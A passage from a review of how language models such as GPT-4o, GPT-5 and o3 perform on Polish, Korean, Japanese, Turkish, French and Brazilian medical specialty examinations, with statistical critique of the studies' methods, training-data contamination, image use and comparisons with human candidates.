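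Grzybowski and colleagues provide a partial test by comparing models with people on Poland's two final examinations for graduates, the LEK for medicine and the LDEK for dentistry. Each has 200 items and a pass mark of 56%. Across the four sessions from autumn 2022 to spring 2024, candidates averaged about 163 points in medicine and 150 in dentistry, while GPT-4o averaged 179 and 139. The dental average was 13 points lower for candidates and 40 points lower for GPT-4o, so the dental examination's difficulty explains only part of the model's drop.

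Difficulty reading Polish does not explain it either. The examination centre publishes expert English translations of many of these papers, and GPT-4o scored 73.9% on the dental items in Polish and 72.5% in English. Smaller models did worse in Polish. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 51.3% on the medical items in Polish and 64.7% in English, and it passed one of 13 papers in Polish but all 13 in English. The gap was less than two points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

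The human averages slightly overstate what candidates know, because since 2022, 70% of the questions on both examinations have come from a public database that candidates can study. Ministerstwo Zdrowia reports that the most common score on the LEK rose from 137 to 175 as a result. The database helps candidates on both papers, so it should not distort the comparison between medicine and dentistry much. The PES has no such database, so its human scores are a better measure of what doctors know.

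### GPT-4o against 29,450 doctors

Grzybowski and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the latest available PES paper in each of 72 specialties, 8,532 items in total. It averaged 75.4% and passed 68 papers according to their results table, though the text gives six failures rather than four. The cheaper GPT-4o mini averaged 55.0% and passed 20. Dentistry was again the weakest field across the 17 models in the study, with orthodontics among the five lowest specialties for ten of them. Laboratory diagnostics was most often among the five highest.

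CEM publishes every candidate's PES result under a code number, so the team could compare GPT-4o with 29,450 doctors in 68 specialties. GPT-4o scored above the doctors' median in 43 specialties, including 23 where it was in the top quarter, and below the median in the other 25. It scored higher than every candidate in thoracic surgery and lower than every candidate in audiology and phoniatrics (disorders of hearing and voice), but those groups had only six and nine people, respectively.

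One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o sat only the latest paper in each specialty, while the team pooled the doctors' scores from up to 12 sessions between 2008 and 2024. GPT-4o's rank could therefore be a place or two too high or too low if the latest paper was easier or harder than usual. The model probably does score somewhat above the typical candidate overall, but its rank in any single specialty is uncertain.

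### Could the models have seen the papers?

Pokrywka and colleagues thought it unlikely that the newer GPT-4 version had learned the answer keys, and the scores offer some support for this. The newer version, which could have seen the archives, beat the older one by a few points in most fields but did worse on some dental papers from the same archives. If it had learned the keys, it should have improved on all the papers, and by much more.

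This argument does not cover later models, because the 2018–2022 papers are now a public dataset of questions and answers that developers use to rank models. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a Polish-language model, gives the model's score on this dataset as 50.2%. CEM also posts recent papers on its website as quizzes with the official answers. A score from 2025 or 2026 is convincing only if the exam paper is newer than the model's training data.

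Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, looked for signs that models had been trained on the exam questions. Their web search found no PES questions and only a few from the LEK. They also estimated how many questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 LEK and LDEK papers a model had seen in training. The estimates were low, but no lower for 2026 than for 2015, although a model can hardly have trained on an examination newer than itself. This may be because recent LEK and LDEK papers reuse questions from the public database, or because the method is imprecise. The estimates did not cover the PES, so they give little information about it.

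### Orthopaedics: 15 runs with three roles

*Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination in orthopedics* (Maciąg, Bujak and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed study of a single Polish specialty. The team, from the Medical University of Warsaw, tested ChatGPT on five papers of 120 questions each, 600 in all. They uploaded each paper as one Word file with its X-rays and scans in place, and asked for the best answer to every question. They opened a new chat for each run and did not use web browsing.

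They ran every paper three times, each time giving ChatGPT a different role: an experienced academic surgeon who teaches postgraduates (the "Professor"), a board-certified surgeon in routine practice (the "Specialist") or a trainee preparing for the examination (the "Resident"). The article describes the prompts inconsistently. One passage calls the Professor prompt detailed, the Specialist prompt concise and the Resident prompt basic, but a later one describes the assigned role as the only difference between them.

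ChatGPT's accuracy averaged 81% over the 15 runs, ranging from 68.3% (82 correct answers) to 85.8% (103). The 439 doctors who sat the examination in those years averaged 57.64%, so even the worst run scored more than ten points above their average. The doctors' average is below the pass mark, which is surprising because almost half of all PES candidates reach 75%. Orthopaedics is probably one of the harder papers.

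The pass mark is 60%. The article uses 75% as its benchmark for passing, but that is the mark that exempts a candidate from the oral. All 15 runs passed the written test, though the worst would still have had to take the oral. The abstract understates this result by describing ChatGPT as able to "approach or exceed" the passing threshold.

### Did the role make a difference?

The study measured how far the three prompts agreed with a statistic called kappa. Two test takers who are both right most of the time will often agree by luck alone, and kappa corrects for that. If *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

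κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa measures agreement between test takers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa, which compares three or more test takers, was 0.571 for the three prompts, a level common guidelines call moderate. Cohen's kappa, which compares two, ranged from 0.518 to 0.632 across the pairs of prompts and was highest for Professor and Resident.

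The article doesn't state whether "agreement" means choosing the same letter or being right on the same questions, but the second reading fits better. If each prompt gets 81% of the questions right, two prompts would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 0.81² + 0.19², or about 69%, of the questions. A kappa of 0.571 would then mean that they actually matched on about 87%. Under the first reading, they would choose the same letter on only about 66% of the questions. Two prompts that are each right 81% of the time must both be right on at least 62%, so their mistakes would have to fall on almost entirely different questions, which is unlikely.

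On the more plausible reading, changing the role turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on about 13% of questions, or some 80 of the 600. These changes mostly cancelled out. The team compared the prompts using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions answered correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other, and checks whether the split is lopsided. The Specialist prompt did significantly worse than both the Professor prompt (p = 0.016) and the Resident prompt (p < 0.001). The Professor and Resident prompts did not differ significantly.

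With 80 such questions, a p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 questions in 600, or three to four percentage points. The effect is small, and the role may not have caused it. The team ran each prompt only once per paper, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the role from ordinary variation between runs. On the Japanese veterinary examinations, o3's answers varied between runs on 9% of the items. Answering 120 questions in one chat adds to the problem, because one bad run can lower a prompt's total by many items at once. McNemar's test doesn't account for this, since it treats every question as independent.

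Maciąg and colleagues are cautious about why the Specialist prompt led to more mistakes. They reject the simple explanation that ChatGPT overthinks when told to act as an expert, because the extra mistakes were not confined to complicated questions and the biggest gap with the Resident prompt was on standard items. On the Spanish examinations, telling ChatGPT to act as an expert had made almost no difference.

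The wording of a prompt can matter much more when it concerns the form of the answer. Grzybowski and colleagues had ended their prompt with a sample reply, "The correct answer is B." Lasik and colleagues found that this made some models favour B. After they replaced it with a plain instruction and restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. The score of the strongest model they tested changed by less than one point. Weaker models are evidently more sensitive to the wording, though nobody has repeated the GPT-4o test with the new prompt.

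### Figures that do not fit together

The orthopaedics article leaves some questions open, most importantly which model the team tested. It calls the model ChatGPT-4, but its methods section describes "the advanced reasoning model available at the time of testing", and GPT-4 is not a reasoning model. The article also gives no test dates. Testing must have come after the spring 2025 session, so the model could be any of several. Without the model's name, readers cannot properly compare the 81% with other models' scores or check whether the training data included the earlier papers and their published answers.

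The number of sessions is also unclear. The article describes five consecutive sessions from autumn 2023 to spring 2025, but only four fall in that span. The simplest explanation is that the first date is wrong, since spring 2023 to spring 2025 would include five.

The paper gives ChatGPT's error rate on radiology questions, which include an X-ray or scan, as 38% in the text and 50% in the table. The table's counts support 50%, because ChatGPT made 36 errors in 72 answers (24 questions asked three times each). With only 24 questions, the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The 67% error rate for knee questions is even less certain, because there were only seven.

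A larger doubt is that the counts by question type add up to 558 questions instead of 600. The error rate for standard questions (206 errors, or 21.66%) fits 317 questions, but the article counts 395. With 317, the four types add up to 480, exactly four papers. The counts by topic, however, add up to 600. If the 342 errors came from 600 questions, accuracy was 81%, as the article reports. If they came from 480, it was about 76%. ChatGPT passes comfortably in either case, but at 76% it would only just reach the mark for skipping the oral.

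### From 61% to 81%

Pokrywka and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on five earlier orthopaedics exam papers, from 2018 to 2020. The newer GPT-4 version scored between 55% and 64%, averaging about 61%, and passed four of the five, while the older version passed one. The Warsaw result is about 20 percentage points above the newer version's average.

Most of that gain probably comes from a better model, but the two studies differ in other ways. Pokrywka's program gave the models only the text of the papers, without the images, and they had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The later papers may also have been easier, but the 2024 study gives no scores for the doctors who sat the earlier ones, so their difficulty is unknown. Giving the model a whole paper in one file, instead of one question per call, should, if anything, have made the later test harder.

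### GPT-5 on the diabetology paper

*Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5* (Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues, 2026) refers in its title to the "Official Clinical Diabetology Specialty Examination" without naming a country. The examination is Poland's spring 2025 PES in diabetology, taken from the CEM archive. The article describes its 120 questions as randomly chosen, but the whole examination has 120 questions. The examiners had withdrawn three, which left 117.

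In October 2025, the team put the questions in Polish to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, one at a time in a single long chat with each model. GPT-5 answered 92 correctly (78.6%) and Gemini 80 (68.4%). Both passed, but only GPT-5 would have been exempt from the oral exam. The exam paper is newer than GPT-5's training data. The difference between the models is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0455), and the table comparing their answers question by question covers only 115 of the 117 questions, with 91 correct answers for GPT-5.

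After each answer, the team asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average was 5, so it gave a 5 every time, including for its 25 wrong answers. Gemini's average was 4.957, which is a total of five points below the maximum over the whole exam. These ratings would not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

Studies of GPT-4o on other PES papers had mixed results on this point. In *Performance of the ChatGPT-4o Language Model in Solving the Ophthalmology Specialization Exam*, GPT-4o's confidence was significantly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, which used the vascular surgery paper, the differences were not significant.

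Kowalczyk and colleagues also cite GPT-5's results in child and adolescent psychiatry and in endocrinology. The table compares the recent single-specialty scores with the newer GPT-4 version's average scores in Pokrywka's study, taken over the three papers from spring 2018 to spring 2019.

| Specialty | Newer GPT-4, average of three papers | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 67.2% | GPT-4o: 78.3% |
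| Child and adolescent psychiatry | 75.3% | GPT-5: 80.8% |
| Diabetology | 58.3% | GPT-5: 78.6% |
| Endocrinology | 57.8% | GPT-5: 76.5% |

The later models score higher in every row of the table, and they gain most where GPT-4 was weakest. GPT-5's three scores are within five points of each other, while GPT-4's averages in the same specialties span more than 17 points. Near the pass mark, gains of this size turn many fails into passes, as the binomial example showed. None of the four specialties is dental, so the table does not show whether GPT-5 has closed the gap in dentistry.

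Kowalczyk and colleagues cite a 2025 diabetology study whose results are hard to believe. GPT-3.5 scored 60.7% on three papers, higher than GPT-4o's 54.8%, yet in Pokrywka's study GPT-3.5 never scored above 38.3% on five earlier diabetology papers. The 20-point gain in the table is therefore a safer measure of progress than a comparison with the 2025 study.

### The same questions without the multiple-choice cues

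Pokrywka and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model might pick the right option from the wording of the answers, and that open questions could give very different results. Two years later, Lasik and colleagues tested this by collecting more than 38,000 questions from Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory examinations and rewriting 68% of them, including about 7,000 from the PES.

The researchers changed the questions in four ways. Many PES items are combination items like those in Japan's examination. One from family medicine in 2019 lists five possible signs of sepsis in children. For combination items, the model had to name every correct statement itself. The researchers removed options such as "answers C and D are correct" and asked for all the correct answers. In other questions, they replaced the right option with one stating that none of the answers was correct. They removed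 all the options from the remaining questions, so the model had to write an answer.

The best model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 31 points on the Polish examinations. Its score dropped from 66.6% to 39.7% on PES items with numbered statements, and from 74.2% to 39.1% on those that no longer included the correct option.

Part of this drop has causes other than shortcuts. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, but five statements can form 32 different sets, so a random guess at the exact set is right about 3% of the time. Many doctors would also struggle with a question whose right answer had been removed, and the study has no human scores on the rewritten versions. One model, Microsoft's MediPhi, improved on the Polish questions because it chose "none of the answers is correct" too readily.

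The open questions come closest to how a doctor would use ChatGPT, and the best model answered 63% of them correctly on average. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers. The team compared its marking with that of medical experts on 743 answers and found a kappa of 0.649, which corresponds to agreement on about 84% of them. The model was more lenient, accepting 270 answers where the experts accepted 220, so the true scores on open questions are probably somewhat lower. The study left out OpenAI's flagship models because of cost, so it does not estimate how far ChatGPT's own PES scores would fall.

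## Surgical and radiology board examinations in Korea, Japan, Turkey and France

The Warsaw study of Polish orthopaedics included only 24 questions with an X-ray or scan, too few to judge how well ChatGPT reads images. Japanese researchers have tested the models on far more image questions, 104 from the surgical board and 233 from the radiology board. The Korean, Turkish, French and Brazilian studies used mainly text questions.

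### Korea: questions that candidates remembered

Korean surgeons take their board examination at the end of residency. The first part has 200 multiple-choice questions. Those who pass it take a second part based on clinical images and video clips of operations.

The Korean Academy of Medical Science restricts access to the real exam questions, so *ChatGPT goes to the operating room* (Oh, Choi and Lee, 2023) used questions that candidates remembered from the first part of the 2020, 2021 and 2022 exams. It excluded every question with a photograph, scan or graph because the models could not process images at the time. This left 280 questions, fewer than half of the 600 in the three exams.

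ChatGPT was given the questions in Korean through its website in March 2023. GPT-3.5 answered 131 of the 280 correctly (46.8%). GPT-4, tested the day after its release, answered 214 correctly (76.4%).

| Subspecialty | Items | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrine | 47 | 36.2% | 78.7% |
| Breast | 45 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| Lower gastrointestinal | 40 | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| Upper gastrointestinal | 37 | 45.9% | 81.1% |
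| General | 37 | 48.6% | 75.7% |
| Paediatric | 18 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Liver, bile ducts and pancreas | 17 | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| Vascular | 17 | 29.4% | 70.6% |
| Transplantation | 11 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Trauma and critical care | 11 | 45.5% | 63.6% |

(The item counts follow from the published percentages.)

GPT-4's accuracy varied less between subspecialties than GPT-3.5's, and much of the remaining variation may be chance. A model that was 76.4% accurate on every subject would get seven or fewer of the 11 trauma questions right about one time in four. GPT-4 correctly answered 101 questions that GPT-3.5 had missed, but missed 18 that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Oh and colleagues could not explain why GPT-4 missed those 18.

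Oh and colleagues had no candidates' scores to compare with ChatGPT's 76.4%. The answer key also seems to have come from candidates, because the researchers describe checking ChatGPT's answers against those of examinees. An error in such a key would usually cost the model a mark. But people may remember clear questions better than confusing ones, which would make the remembered questions easier than the real paper. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether ChatGPT would pass.

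### Japan's surgical board

The Japan Surgical Society sells its past papers with the official answers, so researchers there do not have to rely on questions recalled from memory. Doctors sit the examination after a three-year surgical training programme. Each paper has 100 questions with five options each. Some questions have two correct options, and candidates must choose both.

Maruyama, Toyama and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training by Assessing GPT-4 and GPT-4o*, used the exam papers from 2021 to 2023 and left out three questions as unsuitable. In June 2024 they gave the other 297 to GPT-4 and GPT-4o in Japanese. They added a short English instruction to give the chosen option at the end, which let the models reason first. The one-letter answers in the large Polish study had not allowed this.

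GPT-4 answered 163 questions correctly (55%) and GPT-4o 231 (78%). The candidates averaged about 90%. (The abstract labels the models' scores "text-only", but they include the images. From text alone, GPT-4 got 164 right and GPT-4o 225.)

Between 90% and 98% of candidates passed each year. Maruyama and colleagues do not give the pass mark, so it is unclear from their study whether 78% would have been enough to pass.

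| Subject | Items | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive surgery | 134 | 42% | 70% | 89% |
| Cardiovascular surgery | 44 | 68% | 98% | 91% |
| Thoracic surgery | 30 | 57% | 63% | 88% |
| Paediatric surgery | 30 | 70% | 73% | 92% |
| Breast and endocrine surgery | 30 | 67% | 93% | 90% |
| Emergency care and anaesthesia | 29 | 66% | 86% | 91% |
| All | 297 | 55% | 78% | 90% |

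In Maruyama and colleagues' table, GPT-4o beat the candidates in cardiovascular surgery and, narrowly, in breast and endocrine surgery, although their discussion section incorrectly states that neither model reached the candidates' level on any question. Both leads were small. One more mistake in breast and endocrine surgery would have put GPT-4o level with the candidates, and someone with a true accuracy of 91% would get at least 43 of the 44 cardiovascular questions right about one time in twelve. GPT-4o's deficits were much larger, at 25 points in thoracic surgery and 19 in both digestive and paediatric surgery.

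The Japanese team used a later version of GPT-4 than Oh and colleagues did, but the model scored only 61% on the 193 questions without images, about 15 points below the Korean result. The two-answer questions probably explain part of the gap, and the Korean questions, which were recalled from memory, may have been easier than a full exam paper.

### The same questions with and without their images

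GPT-4o scored 67% on questions with images and 83% on questions without them. It may have read the images badly, or the image questions may have been harder for other reasons. The scores can't show which, because the two sets contained different questions.

Maruyama and colleagues therefore also ran a paired test, giving each model the 104 image questions twice, once with the images and once with only the text. Because the questions are the same both times, their difficulty cannot explain a difference in the scores.

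GPT-4o answered 64 of the 104 questions correctly without the images (62%) and 70 with them (67%). One sentence in the article swaps the two percentages, but the tables and totals support this order. The p-value was 0.20, meaning that if images made no difference, a gap of this size or larger would appear about one time in five. GPT-4 scored 46 without the images and 47 with them.

A gain of six questions conceals a larger number of changed answers. If the images turned *g* wrong answers into right ones and *l* right answers into wrong ones, McNemar's test uses the statistic

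(*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*).

*g* − *l* is 6, and a p-value of 0.20 requires *g* + *l* to be 22, so GPT-4o got about 14 questions right only with the images and about eight right only without them. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives more than 30 changed answers and a net gain of one. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs and the researchers asked each question only once per condition.

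The test could easily have missed a gain of several percentage points from giving GPT-4o the images. With 22 changed answers, the net gain would have had to reach ten questions, or nearly ten percentage points, to be statistically significant. An American study that Maruyama and colleagues cite found that GPT-4's score on questions for the US licensing examination rose from 83.6% to 90.7% when it received the images.

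The 62% score without images is more surprising, because random guessing would get at most one in five questions right on average. The text and answer options must often have been enough to answer the questions. Models also did about as well on Spain's January 2026 exam when researchers withheld the images.

Photographs taken during operations were a weak point, although only five questions had them. GPT-4o answered two of the five correctly with the photographs and three without. In one reply, the model recognised a liver operation but misidentified which resection the surgeons had performed. In images of a tumour in the middle of the chest, it did not mention or could not identify the tumour and the nearby recurrent nerve, which controls the voice. In images of a groin hernia repair, it mistook blood vessels in the lower abdominal wall for the vas deferens, the duct that carries sperm.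 Surgeons must tell these structures apart before cutting or clipping anything.

### Measuring models and surgeons on one scale

A raw score depends on both the test taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Japanese candidates averaged 84.2% on the 2021 surgical examination and 92.7% in both 2022 and 2023, but the averages alone do not show whether the questions became easier or the candidates better. Miyamoto, Nakaura and colleagues (2026), in *A Rasch-based analysis*, used a statistical model that separates ability from difficulty to compare newer language models with surgeons on Japan's surgical specialist examination.

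The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives every test taker an ability *a* and every question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(right) = exp(*a* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*a* − *b*)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% at two units above, and falls to 27% at one unit below. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty, *a* − *b*, is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. *Evaluating chatbots in psychiatry* applies the same model to chatbots on a Taiwanese psychiatry exam paper.

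In Maruyama's study, the average candidate's accuracy was 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and GPT-4o's was 78%, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. If all the questions were equally difficult, the difficulty would cancel out, and GPT-4o's ability would be about 0.94 logits (ln 9 − ln 3.5) below the average candidate's.

When every test taker answers every question, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their raw scores. It is more useful when people have taken different exam papers, because it can estimate everyone's ability on the same scale if the papers share some questions or test takers. It can also flag a test taker whose answers do not fit the model, such as one who misses easy questions but gets hard ones right.

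Comparisons between people and machines are weakest in assuming that each question has the same difficulty for everyone. GPT-4o's results on the surgical board fit that assumption badly. With a deficit of 0.94 logits in every subject, it would be expected to answer about 35 of the 44 cardiovascular questions correctly, but it answered 43. A test taker with that expected score would do this well less than one time in a thousand. In digestive surgery, the same deficit predicts about 102 correct answers out of 134, and GPT-4o got 94. These estimates are rough because they treat all questions within a subject as equally hard, but the cardiovascular result is too far from the prediction for that to matter much.

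The simulated "stronger candidates" in the Spanish four-profession study followed the same formula, but the real models did not behave like them. A language model can therefore be far better or worse in some subjects than a surgeon with the same ability score. Researchers who report a single ability score for a model should also report how well its answers fit the formula.

### Japan's radiology board

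Candidates for Japan's diagnostic radiology board need at least five years of training in the specialty. For *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) began testing eight models in April 2025 on the board's 2021, 2023 and 2024 exams. They used 233 questions, all with images. Most of the 477 images were CT or MRI scans. The team removed the captions and gave the models each question with and without its images.

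The radiological society publishes no official answers, so at least three board-certified radiologists had to agree on each answer, and the team dropped questions on which they disagreed. This made the answer key more reliable, but removing ambiguous questions probably also made the set somewhat easier than the real exams.

| Model | Right with images | Right without images | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
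| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 (42%) | 102 (44%) | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o | 121 (52%) | 113 (48%) | 0.302 |
| GPT-4.5 | 155 (67%) | 138 (59%) | 0.030 |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 (61%) | 129 (55%) | 0.134 |
| o3 | 168 (72%) | 156 (67%) | 0.126 |
| o4-mini | 163 (70%) | 151 (65%) | 0.134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 (55%) | 132 (57%) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162 (70%) | 137 (59%) | 0.001 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, first released in November 2023, got 42% right with the images, while its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, got 72%. But o3 also scored highest without the images, at 67%, where guessing would give about 19%, so most of its lead over the older models came from what it could work out from the text. Reasoning models generally did better, although Hirano and colleagues could not tell whether the reasoning itself or greater knowledge was responsible.

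Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, gained most from the images, answering 25 more questions correctly with them. Its accuracy on questions with MRI scans rose from 49% to 67%. This is good evidence that the model used the pictures' content. GPT-4.5's gain of 17 questions is less certain. Testing eight models makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance, and a common correction lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Gemini's p-value of 0.001 meets that threshold, but GPT-4.5's 0.030 does not.

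Hirano and colleagues report no candidates' scores, so their study cannot show where a score of 72% would rank among trainees. Some of the exam papers also predate the models' training cutoffs. Only members of the society can download the papers, which makes it less likely that the models were trained on them, but the team could not rule this out.

They then examined the models' explanations, using the 92 questions from 2024. Two radiologists, one with two years of experience and one with 18, rated the replies of four models from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which model wrote each reply. Each rating covered both the reading of the image and the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a median of 4 from one radiologist and 5 from the other. The medians for o3 were 4 and 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a median of 3 from both, and GPT-4 Turbo a median of 2 from both.

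One question describes a man in his thirties who briefly lost the ability to speak properly. The right diagnosis is oligodendroglioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. GPT-4 Turbo placed the tumour on the wrong side of the brain. Claude located it correctly but wrote that it took up the contrast dye evenly, which it did not. Both models chose lymphoma, and the two radiologists each rated their replies 1. o3 and Gemini correctly described the slight dye uptake and small calcium deposits that point to oligodendroglioma, and the two radiologists each rated their replies 5.

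The two radiologists agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.855, a measure that counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Both rated Gemini's replies at least as highly as o3's, and one rated them significantly higher, although o3 had more right answers across the three papers. Exam scores therefore may not reflect differences in how well models read images.

A radiologist who knows that an answer is wrong will probably rate its explanation lower, and the more experienced rater had also helped set the 2024 answer key. The raters gave only one overall score, so readers cannot tell how often a model reached the right diagnosis from a misread scan, which is the error a hospital would most want to know about.

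### Orthopaedic boards in Turkey and Japan

The first stage of Turkey's orthopaedic board examination is a written paper of 100 questions with five options each. The board uses the Nedelsky method to set a new pass mark for every paper. Experts strike out the options in each question that a barely competent candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. The pass mark is the sum of the candidate's expected marks, so a question with two options left adds half a mark.

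Yağar, Gümüşoğlu and Asfuroğlu (2025), in *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT-4o on the Turkish Orthopedics and Traumatology Board Examination*, entered 14 exam papers from 2010 to 2023 into ChatGPT in Turkish. Later summaries sometimes call the model GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o. It averaged 70.2 points, with scores from 61 to 84, while the candidates averaged 58. The candidates' yearly averages ranged from 53.6 to 64.6 and their individual scores from 29 to 88, so the best candidate scored higher than GPT-4o did on any paper.

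Results by subspecialty are available for the exam papers from 2010 to 2014. GPT-4o did best in basic science (93%) and worst on the leg and foot (60%). The candidates also did worst on the leg and foot (49%), but did best in reconstruction (66%). Yağar and colleagues think that GPT-4o does better on questions of theory than on those that need clinical interpretation. That would fit its result in basic science, but it also scored 84% on the spine and 83% on the arm and hand, which are clinical fields.

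GPT-4o got 62% of the 73 image questions right and 70% of the 1,327 others, a difference that is not statistically significant. The researchers found no figures for how candidates had done on the image questions, and they did not retest GPT-4o on those questions with the images removed.

The 70.2 may overstate or understate GPT-4o's ability. The Turkish board publishes much of its examination material in open-access books, so the model's training data, which run to October 2023, may include many of the questions. Yağar and colleagues also did not check whether the older answers still match current practice. If treatment has changed since 2010, a model could lose marks for an up-to-date answer.

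*Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* (Russell, Rosen and Vella-Baldacchino, 2025) reviewed 16 studies. Six of these tested knowledge, and the Turkish study was the only one in which ChatGPT outscored the people who took the same examination. The other five used American questions and older models. In the comparison that the review's abstract highlights, GPT-4 scored 47.2% and orthopaedic residents 74.2%. Reasoning models have since done much better. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on 702 questions and found the best ones close to experts.

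Japan's orthopaedic board is a computer-based test of 100 questions in 120 minutes. Candidates must have completed two years of general clinical training and three years and nine months in orthopaedics. Each question has five options, and candidates may have to choose one, two or three. The subjects range from bone metabolism to rehabilitation and medical insurance. Nakajima, Fujimori and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison Between GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4V*, tested the three models on the 2021 to 2023 exams. According to Maruyama and colleagues, the images did not raise the accuracy of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts them, which matches their own result in general surgery.

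### France and Brazil

Tested in French, ChatGPT correctly answered 165 of the 213 items (77.5%) on the French plastic surgery board's October 2024 written examination. Under the official grading scale, however, those answers earned 58.72 points out of 100. This met the minimum for a pass but would have ranked 36th among 38 candidates.

The number of questions in each subject explains only part of the difference. ChatGPT did well in the largest subjects, such as the chest and abdomen (40 of 49), and badly in some small ones, such as the head and neck (2 of 9). Giving all ten subjects equal weight would lower its score to about 70%. The official scale must therefore also weight individual items unequally or deduct marks for some mistakes.

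ChatGPT answered 30 of the 34 medico-legal items correctly, although they concern French rules and earlier models had often failed on local rules in other countries. It answered one of the four items with images correctly. The researchers call the model ChatGPT-4, but they used the free website in December 2024, when free users normally got GPT-4o.

In Brazil, the surgical questions come from residency entrance examinations, which are closer to Spain's MIR than to a board examination. *Performance of the Artificial Intelligence large language models* (2026) compares versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on questions about surgical subspecialties. GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini did not differ significantly in accuracy, while GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better. Doctors take these examinations before surgical training, so the results measure surgical knowledge at the level of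 a medical graduate.

### What the written papers leave out

All these scores come from written or computer-based tests. The studies did not use Korea's second part, which includes video clips of operations, or Turkey's second stage, a structured clinical and practical examination. Brazilian orthopaedic surgeons also face practical examinations and case analyses before certification (*Evaluation of the Performance of ChatGPT/Artificial Intelligence in the Multiple-Choice Test*). Japan's orthopaedic board used to interview candidates but now relies on the computer test.

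No written exam tests whether someone can operate. Naming the nerve a surgeon is most likely to injure during a hernia repair does not show whether the candidate would avoid it in surgery. Trainers judge that mostly by watching trainees operate.

Language models do not yet seem able to take over the assessment of surgical skill. Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, had five trainee eye surgeons stitch a ten-centimetre wound in pig tissue before and after a course. The models rated photographs of the stitching consistently but did not detect the improvement after training. This was a small pilot with only ten wounds.

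Written questions also test little of the judgement that surgeons need during an operation. The examiner has already chosen what the surgeon can see and listed the right course of action among five options. In the operating theatre, scar tissue may have distorted the anatomy and blood may hide it, and the surgeon has to decide, sometimes within a minute, whether to go on, change the plan, call a colleague or stop. The photographs from operations in the Japanese papers come nearest to this, and GPT-4o did badly on them. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gave six models simulated oral-board cases, which come closer to testing a plan, though still only in words.

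Care after an operation is the hardest part of surgery to test with multiple-choice questions. After part of the bowel has been removed, a leak where the ends join may at first cause only a faster pulse and a patient who seems a little worse than the day before. Examiners do ask about such complications, but a question would list those signs in one sentence and offer five explanations, so the candidate wouldn't have to notice them. On the ward, somebody has to examine the patient repeatedly, notice the change while looking after many others, and decide whether to operate again.

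## How results vary with model, language and human comparison group

The table puts results from the main examinations side by side. A dash means that the researchers gave no figure.

| Examination | Year of paper | Model | Accuracy | Pass mark | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, medical licence | 2025 | GPT-5 | 96.3% | 80% (required section), 73.7% (general) | about 77% (general section) |
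| China, physician licence | 2021 | o1 pro | 75.0% | 60% | – |
| China, physician licence | 2022 | GPT-4 | 73.7% | 60% | 68.8% (medical students) |
| Taiwan, traditional medicine | 2022 | GPT-4 | 43.9% | 60% | 70.0% and 78.4% (two residents) |
| Spain, MIR | January 2025 | o1 | 92.6% (text only) | ranking | 56.6% (candidates), 94.3% (instructors) |
| Spain, MIR | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | ranking | 65.5% (candidates), 97.0% (instructors) |
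| Poland, orthopaedics | 2023–2025 | ChatGPT, version unclear | 81% | 60% | 57.6% |
| Poland, diabetology | 2025 | GPT-5 | 78.6% | 60% | – |
| Turkey, orthopaedics | 2010–2023 | GPT-4o | 70.2% | new for each paper | 58% |
| Korea, surgery | 2020–2022 | GPT-4 | 76.4% (recalled items, text only) | – | – |
| Japan, surgery | 2021–2023 | GPT-4o | 78% | – | 90% |
| Japan, radiology | 2021–2024 | o3 | 72% | – | – |
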